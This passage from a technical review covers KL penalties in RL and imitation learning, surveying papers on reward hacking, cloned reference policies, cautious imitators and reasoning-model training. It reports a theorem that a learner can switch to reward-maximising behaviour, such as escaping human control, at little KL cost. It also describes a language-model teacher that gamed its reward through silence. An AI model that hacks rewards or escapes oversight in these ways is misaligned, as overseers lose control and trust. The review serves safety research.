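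In tests across four settings, including training on human preferences, penalising divergence in visited states reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty on actions. For a language model that writes a single answer, the state is the text so far, so the divergence between whole answers already covers the states it visits. Penalising visited states should matter more for agents whose actions change their surroundings over many steps.

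### Correcting the reward model

All these penalties use distance from the reference policy as a sign that the reward may be wrong. Xu and colleagues instead train the reward model to be pessimistic about answers that the human comparisons do not support. They repeatedly use best-of-64 sampling to find answers that the reward model scores highly, then lower those scores relative to the scores of the reference policy's answers. A second term in the loss trains the model to keep predicting the human choices, so high scores are easiest to lower where no comparison supports them.

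They then trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts with each kind of reward model, with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged the results against human summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

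A large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. Training without a penalty failed badly with the ordinary reward model, as the over-optimisation curves would suggest. With the pessimistic reward model, however, the language model did well at a divergence of 114 nats, and adding the penalty made it worse.

However, the two best results are almost equal, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a pessimistic reward model can replace the KL penalty than that it improves on it. Xu and colleagues found a larger advantage on film reviews, where their method scored 98.3 and training with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty scored 91.8. The method also has its own coefficient, which sets the degree of pessimism.

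### Penalising only doubtful samples

A KL penalty also discourages departures from the reference policy that the reward model scores correctly. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in image generation by penalizing only about 10% of the samples in each batch. They rank every image by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, then penalize those that rank much higher on the proxy than on the others, because their proxy reward is suspect. They also update the reference policy during training and give extra credit to good images that differ from the rest.

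In one experiment, the model learned to draw legible text, and the proxy reward was the accuracy of that text. In another, it learned to follow instructions about the number, position and properties of objects. The table also includes scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | Object accuracy | HPSv3 after object training |
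|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every sample | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the images became noisy and their backgrounds blurred. Penalising every sample preserved image quality but slowed learning. GARDO was nearly as accurate as unpenalised training. It also preserved quality on the text task, but on the object task its HPSv3 score fell slightly below the original model's, while penalising every sample raised the score.

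He et al. also report good results on several other quality measures, but two of these are the reward models used to select the suspect images, so they are not independent tests. The selection works only if the other reward models do not share the proxy's mistakes. If all three overrate the same bad image, it is not selected and receives no penalty.

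## When the reference policy is a poor copy of the demonstrator

A KL penalty is a good safeguard only if the reference policy accurately predicts what the demonstrator would do. The reference policy is usually a clone of the demonstrator, and it has to predict actions in situations that the demonstrations never covered. If it is overconfident in those situations, the penalty discourages the learner from departing from a bad prediction. The clone can also spread probability too widely and leave some on actions that the demonstrator would never take, which lets the learner take them with little penalty.

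### Too certain away from the demonstrations

A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements, so a cloned policy often outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution over them. Its mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0 both depend on the state. If the learner's policy is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence for one quantity is

KL(π‖π0) = ln(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²) / (2σ0²) − ½.

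For a given difference in means, the KL divergence from the clone is smallest when the learner's spread matches the clone's, and it then equals (μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²). If the means differ by 0.2, the divergence is 0.02 nats with σ0 = 1, 2 nats with σ0 = 0.1, and 200 nats with σ0 = 0.01. The pull back towards the clone, which is the slope of ln π0 at the learner's mean action, grows by the same factor, from 0.2 with σ0 = 1 to 2,000 with σ0 = 0.01.

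A strong pull toward the reference policy makes sense where many demonstrations agree. But in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues found that cloned policies also become certain where they have no evidence. They cloned demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door and found that the variance of the clone's predictions was small near the recorded movements and close to zero everywhere else. Away from the recordings, it kept falling as cloning continued. The researchers attribute this to the training loss, which makes the network use its limited capacity to fit the demonstrated states and does nothing to favour a sensible variance elsewhere.

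One experiment isolated the effect of variance in simulated walking and running tasks. It used a reference policy whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible return, with the variance held constant at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stayed low or collapsed. With even smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

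Neither rewarding the clone for keeping a wide spread during its training nor combining several networks prevented the collapse. Setting a minimum variance stops the numbers from exploding, but the clone's mean is still a poor guess far from the demonstrations, and the penalty keeps pulling the learner towards it. All the neural-network clones in the main experiments had a minimum variance of about 0.01 and still caused problems.

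### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar states. For example, if the model predicts a mean of 0 with a variance of 1 before any demonstrations, and the similarity of two states at distance d is exp(−d²/2), then after one demonstration the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. A KL penalty towards this policy keeps the learner close to the demonstrator in states near the demonstrations, and does little more than an entropy bonus elsewhere.

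On the door task, the agent had 25 demonstrations and received a reward only for success. With the Gaussian process as its reference policy, it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps. AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many steps. On a simulated running task, one demonstration worked as well as 15.

Another test on the door task changed the reference policy's variance but kept its mean actions the same. Those mean actions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. Agents trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded almost every time, while those trained with variances from neural networks never succeeded more than about 20% of the time and eventually got worse. The misplaced confidence in the neural networks' variances therefore left agents well below the reference policy. The best policy under a KL penalty does at least as well as the reference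 policy, so training probably never got near that best policy.

The Gaussian process has two drawbacks. It slows training because it compares each new state with every demonstrated one. With 1,000 recorded steps, a round of training on the running task took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it took 47. It also needs a useful measure of similarity between states, which is much easier to define for joint angles than for camera images. Rudner and colleagues name images as a subject for further research.

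### Correcting a frozen clone

Recent robot policies often use diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into an action step by step and can represent several different ways of doing a task. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) kept such a clone fixed and trained a small network to correct each short sequence of actions it proposed. The training objective is the predicted return minus β times the squared size of the correction. This penalty has the same form as the KL divergence between two Gaussian policies with the same fixed variance, although it is not itself a KL penalty. It therefore doesn't grow when the clone's action distribution is narrow.

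Training also drops the penalty for a correction if its predicted return is at least as high as that of the clone's original action and slightly below a return the robot has actually achieved from that state. The second condition keeps the learner from exploiting predicted returns that are too high, as they often are early in training. When acting, the robot draws several candidate actions from the clone, corrects each one and carries out the one with the highest predicted return.

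On Tool Hang, a long simulated assembly task, the clone trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. After about 2,000 practice episodes, the corrected policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two other methods also learned corrections, but without strongly constraining the policy to stay close to the clone. They did well on easier tasks, but their performance collapsed on harder ones. Sun and Song also trained a real robot to insert a gear with a tolerance of about a millimetre, screw in a light bulb and fit a belt around two pulleys.

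Sun and Song call the effect of this training "contraction", because the policy concentrates on the better actions among those the clone already proposes. The variety of actions fell most at critical moments, such as just before an insertion, and much less while the arm moved through free space. Since the policy draws on the clone's actions, some of them have to be good to begin with. When they cloned the demonstrations for longer, the clone became more certain but proposed good actions less often, and the best results after further training came from stopping the cloning at an intermediate point.

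In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), Sheng, Bai and colleagues dropped the KL penalty when they fine-tuned a diffusion policy that steers a wheeled robot through simulated homes. Success in unfamiliar homes rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. On a real four-legged robot, successes rose from 10 to 14 in 20 trials, which is too few to be sure of a difference. They write that removing the penalty improved performance, probably because the robot could then adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its original training, but they give no figures comparing training with and without it.

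Their policy was anchored too, because they froze about 93% of the network's weights and limited the size of each update. When they let all the weights change, average success fell back to its starting value of 52.0% and varied much more between runs. Their reward also resembled the bicycle agent's, since it rewarded ending closer to the goal far more than it penalized ending farther away. But the robot could not gain by going back and forth, because training scored each planned path separately and ignored later rewards.

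### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

In these robot experiments, the clone's excessive certainty made the penalty too strong. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies how a clone can make the penalty too weak. A designer who adds a KL penalty for safety wants the learner to stay close to a trusted demonstrator, but the penalty measures the learner's distance from a clone of that demonstrator. The paper gives a two-outcome example in which the distance from the clone is small while the distance from the demonstrator is infinite.

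Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has seen only a limited number of demonstrations. The forward KL from the demonstrator to the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is an excellent clone by the usual standard. If a learner copies the imitator exactly, its KL to the imitator is zero, but its KL to the demonstrator is infinite because it sometimes presses a button that the demonstrator never presses.

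Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the error. If pressing the button brings a high reward, the learner can press it half the time at a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the reference policy, or every time at 4.6 nats. A KL penalty towards the demonstrator would have ruled out pressing the button, however high the reward.

More demonstrations would remove such errors in the button example if the learner met the same situation repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with new situations, where an imitator that reasons carefully has good reason to be uncertain. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, giving more weight to those that fit the data, but hypotheses that have agreed on everything so far can still disagree about what the demonstrator will do next.

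### A cheap switch in a new situation

The paper makes this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program of n bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The main theorem, proved below, concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first time a clock shows a particular number.

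1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator's actions and write a twin of it. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, it predicts the actions of a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The twin needs extra code only to recognise E, calculate the reward, set a target for it and search for a policy that reaches the target. If this takes Δ bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
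3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. When E happens, the twins of all the programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
5. The reward-seeking policy's KL from the imitator is then at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, for all the time that remains.

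If Δ were 100, for example, the learner could switch to the reward-seeking policy with a total KL divergence of at most 69 nats, whether it then acted for a thousand steps or a million. This bound holds however safely the demonstrator behaved. The learner can also imitate the reference policy, adding no KL divergence, until a suitable event occurs, and so save its whole KL budget for the switch.

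This matters when nearly maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward. A safety penalty would at least have to keep such an agent from getting close to the maximum reward, and the theorem implies that only a fairly tight limit on the KL divergence could do so.

More training data helps surprisingly little. As the data comes to include the simplest events, those that would still be new take more bits to describe, but the length of the shortest description grows extremely slowly. For example, an agent's billionth step is a new event that can be described briefly as "step one billion". Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

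They don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure of distance. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two policies' probabilities, would be worse even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A learner limited by total variation distance would move as much probability as it could onto the highest-reward actions, however rare they were under the reference policy. With a KL limit, an action impossible under the reference policy at least remains impossible.

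### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a student, and the learner played a teacher, with the same model as its reference policy. After each student reply, another program scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

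The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is usual for language models, but could not find a good setting. Once the teacher discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the teacher from learning anything. So they built a policy network with a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty turns use few tokens, the teacher could fit many of them into one conversation and collect 0.5 each time. It also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or make sure that the student stayed silent, but the teacher used nearly all of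 it to move toward the same behavior.

The teacher incurred most of its KL penalty in the first few turns. After several empty turns, the reference model assigned a higher probability to more of them, so further silence added almost nothing to the penalty. The reward-seeking policy in the theorem follows the same pattern, incurring one penalty for the switch and very little afterwards.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts in pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with the larger budget or, in comparisons with the untrained base model, the trained teacher.

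| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are about five points or less, so both trained teachers were clearly worse than the base model by this judge's standard, and the larger budget did more harm.

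Cohen and colleagues argue that the teacher was further from real people than from the base model. If a policy always behaves in a way that the reference policy shows with probability p, its KL from the reference policy is at least ln(1/p), so a KL of 10 nats or less requires p to be at least 1 in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher's KL from the people who wrote the data was above 10 nats, although its KL from the base model was not. This is a plausible guess, since nobody counted such conversations.

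### Total divergence and divergence per token

Researchers often report KL per token, which makes long answers easier to compare with short ones, but a lower KL per token may not mean that the teacher stays closer to the base model. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and retrained their teachers with the same total budget of 20 nats, the average budget fell from 0.08 nats per token to 0.04, but the share of empty responses rose. With a total budget of 10 nats, the share stayed about the same.

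The result makes sense if the teacher uses its divergence budget to switch behaviour, because a longer conversation leaves more text after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. The average can be small even when the behaviour has changed almost completely, as in the earlier two-room example.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and switching to a new behaviour adds 20 nats of KL divergence once, for a penalty of 2 units of reward. If the new behaviour earns an extra 0.01 per token, it gains at most 1 in a conversation of 100 tokens, which is too little to offset the penalty, but nearly 5 in a conversation of 500 tokens. A coefficient that works for short tasks may thus be too weak for long ones.

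### How far the argument reaches

The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, a predictor that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there should make us wary of systems that come closer to it. Real clones needn't resemble it, however. The robot clones were too certain in unfamiliar states, and a penalty for departing from them would have been very large for a new strategy. Whether a clone is too certain or too open-minded depends on the type of model and its training, so a designer can't use the theorem to predict which fault to expect.

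The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence that switching requires. A program that recognises an event and searches for a rewarding policy could easily need hundreds of bits, while the experiment's KL budget was 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). The theorem therefore doesn't show that a budget this small is unsafe, though the experiment suggests that it can be, at least for behaviour as simple as silence.

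That evidence comes from one artificial task and one base model that is weak by current standards. The researchers did three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had earned much less reward than the others. A different judge might also have rated the transcripts differently. But the teacher's behaviour changed drastically and lastingly with only a modest amount of KL, and that central observation doesn't depend on the judge.

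Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test one premise of the theorem, that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. The premise rests on the idea that a short program can specify a search for whatever earns the most reward. Silence also has a short description, but one that involves no search. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence, but not that it can turn one into a capable planner with a similarly small divergence. In the conference version of the paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

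A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* had a similar intuition about language models. The contributor thought a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly restrains a model's long-term plans, so the model could still reason its way to blatant reward hacking in well-written paragraphs. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper itself, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, readers compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. One reader offered the untested suggestion of measuring the KL at several scales, for instance on a summary of a text as well as on its tokens, because a strange conversation might look stranger in summary.

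### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed earlier for imitation learning. It keeps all the hypotheses about the demonstrator that are still reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

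A parameter α determines which hypotheses to keep. A hypothesis is kept if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. The table gives a made-up example with three hypotheses and three actions.

| Prediction | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (weight 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 (weight 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
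| Hypothesis 3 (weight 0.1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Lowest probability, α = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lowest probability, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If hypothesis 1 is true, the demonstrator never takes action C. The Bayesian average still gives C a probability of 8%, while the cautious imitator gives it zero. With α = 0.2, the imitator drops hypothesis 3 as too unlikely. Lowering α to 0.05 makes it keep all three hypotheses, which is safer in case hypothesis 3 is true, but it then asks for help half the time.

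As long as the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The learner's KL from the demonstrator is then no larger than its KL from the imitator, so limiting its KL from the imitator also limits its KL from the demonstrator. The penalty therefore rules out any action that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the imitator keeps that hypothesis forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

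The learner must also be able to hand a decision to a person, because sometimes the cautious imitator gives every action a low or zero probability. These requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but they need not stop. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition and would lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

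Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large model. The exact method has to consider every computable hypothesis, but ordinary language-model training produces a single set of predictions, not a list of plausible alternatives. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, they would not rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covered all the important possibilities. Groups of neural networks did not produce reliable uncertainty estimates in the door experiment, which is a practical reason for the same caution.

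Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator would limit what the agent could achieve. One LessWrong reader objected that the method works only until someone wants an AI to do something the demonstrator could not. Another pointed out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it took steps they would never have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this. They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but below the best a superhuman planner could reach.

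### Deferring to a mentor

Later work keeps the idea of asking for help but uses other criteria for when to ask. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL penalty and has the agent maximise reward. The actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world model allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

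The proof uses almost the same construction as the theorem about KL, but a simple new event now makes the agent hand control to the mentor, whereas it gave the KL-limited learner a chance to switch. For every simple event that has never happened, the agent's model includes programs in which that event leads to a reward of −L forever. If these programs have a combined probability of p when the event occurs, the predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. If L is one million, a probability of about two in a million is enough to make the agent call the mentor.

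Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough for a given event, the agent will never bring that event about unless a mentor has done so first. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, so guarding against complicated dangers requires an enormous L. The agent also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, while handing over control less and less often.

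This agent is not computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, though they cite the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues as evidence that neural networks can learn pessimism. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it would avoid a breakthrough that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might also build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

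In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) have the agent measure familiarity by distance, as the Gaussian process does, and ask a mentor what to do when its current state is far from those it knows. They prove that how often it asks and its average shortfall from the mentor's performance both shrink towards zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

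The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of state dimensions grows. For states with n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). After a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would need a much more compact description of what the camera sees.

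*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that is more practical for language models because it needs only the probabilities they already calculate. Consensus sampling is designed for a group of models of which only some are safe. The program draws an answer from one model, checks how likely the others would have been to give it, and usually rejects it if too few of them would. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. Like the cautious imitator, it relies on the lowest probabilities and declines to act when there is too little agreement. However, even harmless models can word their answers so differently that they rarely agree, and the program would then often give no answer.

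## KL penalties in reasoning models trained on checkable answers

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where a program can check the result. The model writes out its reasoning, often at great length, then answers. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. Preference training uses a KL penalty mainly because the learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. Training on checkable answers uses no learned reward model, so this reason largely disappears. Some developers have dropped the penalty, while others keep a very small one.

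### The limit of a small coefficient

Suppose a fraction A of the reference policy's answers to a question are right. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each right answer by e^(1/β), leaves the wrong ones alone and rescales. It is therefore right with probability

μ = A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)).

If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, the optimal policy is right about 40% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. As β shrinks further, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero. Right answers keep their relative probabilities, so each right answer y approaches probability π0(y)/A, where A is the reference policy's accuracy.

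Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model. Among policies that are always right, it has the smallest reverse KL from the reference policy. That KL is −ln A, or 1.61 nats when A is 20%. Dymetman also points out that the effect of a given β depends on how often the reference policy is right. For the optimum to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and twice that if it is right half the time.

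Without a penalty, every policy that is always right earns the same reward, whether it uses a dozen methods or repeats one memorised solution. A small penalty breaks the tie slightly in favour of the filtered model. If the learner keeps only one method, which the reference policy used in a tenth of its right answers, its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, higher than the filtered model's. At β = 0.001, that lowers the objective by 0.0023, so dropping all the other methods still raises the objective overall if the remaining one is even a quarter of a percentage point more reliable.

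### When the network cannot reach the limit

A network may be unable to copy the filtered model, because it would have to give every right answer its proper probability and every wrong answer zero, while choosing one token at a time. Writing one particular right answer is much easier. Dymetman argues that in that case a small β pushes the network towards a few reliable answers, because any gain in accuracy outweighs the divergence penalty.

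This happens in a toy experiment where the learner generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last symbols match. The learner's choice of last symbol can depend only on the middle one. The reference policy is correct about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the trained learner put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can generate by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model puts about 49% of its probability on the six other correct sequences in total.

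The same network could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it would have been wrong more often. The closest version in forward KL is right only 39% of the time. The collapse is therefore a loss only if variety matters as well as accuracy.

Language models can see all the preceding text, so they don't have this handicap, but Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checks still define a filtered model that no standard language model can match. Dymetman presents the collapse as a likely tendency rather than a proven result. Training can also collapse when the learner is able to represent the filtered model, as it did at small values of β when Dymetman let the toy learner see both earlier symbols.

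### The dispute over dropping the penalty

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that many later projects build on, has no KL penalty. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) summarises the argument for removing the penalty, which is that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. DeepSeek kept a penalty when it trained its reasoning model R1, but with a coefficient (β) of only 0.001, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

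The NVIDIA researchers think the case for removing the KL penalty applies mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason coherently and trained it on about 136,000 problems with β = 0.0001. They found that the penalty stabilised training and kept the model's entropy from collapsing. Entropy matters to GRPO because the method scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that group.

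Even at this tiny β, the KL term came to dominate the loss during training, and the updates shrank. The researchers reset the reference policy and cleared the optimiser's stored state several times over eight successive runs, usually when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped rising. The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the original on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

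It is unclear how much the resets contributed to those gains, because the researchers also changed other things between runs, such as the training data and the number of answers per question. With a right-or-wrong reward, a reset hardly changes the optimum, because once β is small, the optimum is the reference policy restricted to right answers, and restricting it again changes nothing. If resets help on such problems, they must do so by changing the path of training, as they seemed to in preference training.

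Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, moved the reference policy continuously instead. After each update, its weights become

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ,

where θ stands for the learner's weights. With η = 0.99, the value that worked best in their tests on search, the reference moves 1% of the way to the learner each time. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on six tests was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO with a fixed reference, and 52.8% with a moving one. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine, the moving reference raised the average score from 31.2% to 34.8%.

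Zhang and Ba also found that they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all the network's weights. They recommend putting the penalty in the loss at each token, whereas Shah and colleagues got their best mathematics results with it in the reward. Zhang and Ba's main evidence is that WARP, a method with a whole-answer penalty and a moving reference, scored only 10.6% on the search task. WARP may differ from GRPO in other ways, so its low score doesn't establish where the penalty should go.

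### Short runs and long runs

The penalty made almost no difference in a shorter experiment. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps with each of three rewards, both with a penalty of β = 0.001 and without one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The model scored 41.48% before this training.

| Reward | With KL penalty | Without |
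|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 53.37% | 53.97% |
| Right answer, plus a bonus for brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% |
| Right answer, plus the self-aligned reward | 54.13% | 53.31% |

The self-aligned reward measures how much more predictable an answer becomes once the model has seen the question, which favours short and relevant answers. Removing the KL penalty lowered accuracy only with this reward, and the answers also became shorter. This would be expected if an anchor matters more when part of the reward is a proxy, but the differences are all under one percentage point and may be noise.

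Problems can take longer to appear. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, the training reward kept rising, but the score on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data, peaked after about 140 steps and then fell. They think the model had learned patterns that worked on the training questions but did not generalise. The answer check was equally reliable on both sets of problems, so the drop wasn't caused by the model exploiting a reward model's errors.

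Training resumed from the best checkpoint, which became the reference policy for a KL penalty. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, the score neither fell nor improved. With the original model as the reference policy, performance deteriorated rapidly.

Measurements after 100 steps suggested a reason. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which is large when the learner neglects things the reference policy does. Huang and colleagues conclude that a reverse KL penalty lets the learner abandon good ways of solving problems. This explanation is plausible, but their main runs put the K3 estimate in the loss, which actually pushes down the forward KL at each token. They got the same pattern with an estimate that has the correct reverse KL gradient, so the direction of the penalty may matter less than they suggest.

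Their remedy, ARMOR, adds one correct answer written by the reference policy to every group of answers, so the learner keeps training on solutions it might otherwise drop. It also optimises a mixture of the learner and the reference policy instead of the learner alone, and it has no KL penalty. With 200 more steps from the best DAPO checkpoint, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which inflates the results on that test, but scores on the other two also improved.

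The added answers kept training stable, and without them performance eventually collapsed. Training on the added answers without the mixture was stable but levelled off at a lower score. Replacing the reference policy every 80 to 160 steps worked better than leaving it fixed. ARMOR is thus still anchored to a reference policy, but through demonstrations from an earlier copy of the model, much as DQfD kept human play in its training data.

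### Why a policy settles on one method

Without a penalty, a learner tends to favour one method even if it could represent the filtered model. Suppose the model solves a problem by one method 15% of the time and by another 5% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. A policy-gradient update raises the score of each right method in proportion to its current probability, because the model samples the likelier one more often. The gap between them therefore widens, although both earn the same reward. If we follow the exact gradient for these three options until the model is right 99% of the time, the two methods have probabilities of 96.5% and 2.5%, a ratio of about 39 to 1. The filtered model would keep the original ratio of 3 to 1, with probabilities of 75% and 25%.

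Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reach the same result in a theoretical model where a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. With a penalty whose coefficient shrinks towards zero, the surviving strategies keep the same relative proportions they had in the starting model. A vanishingly small penalty and no penalty therefore produce different policies in theory, although the difference may never appear in a real run of limited length.

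Cheng and colleagues also looked for this narrowing in practice. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then used a language model to sort answers by solution method, with 16 answers per question from the model before training and 16 from after. Over 240 questions, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used one method for all 16 answers.

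About 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a method that didn't appear among the original model's 16 answers to that question. This doesn't prove that the methods were new, because a method the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

### Success in many attempts

Researchers usually measure variety with Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 27.5% and its Pass@64 is 98%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% but Pass@64 falls to 50%.

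The optimum under a KL penalty would raise the success rate on both problems. Drops in success rate like this one come from training a single network on many problems, because reinforcing what works on one problem can suppress what works on another.

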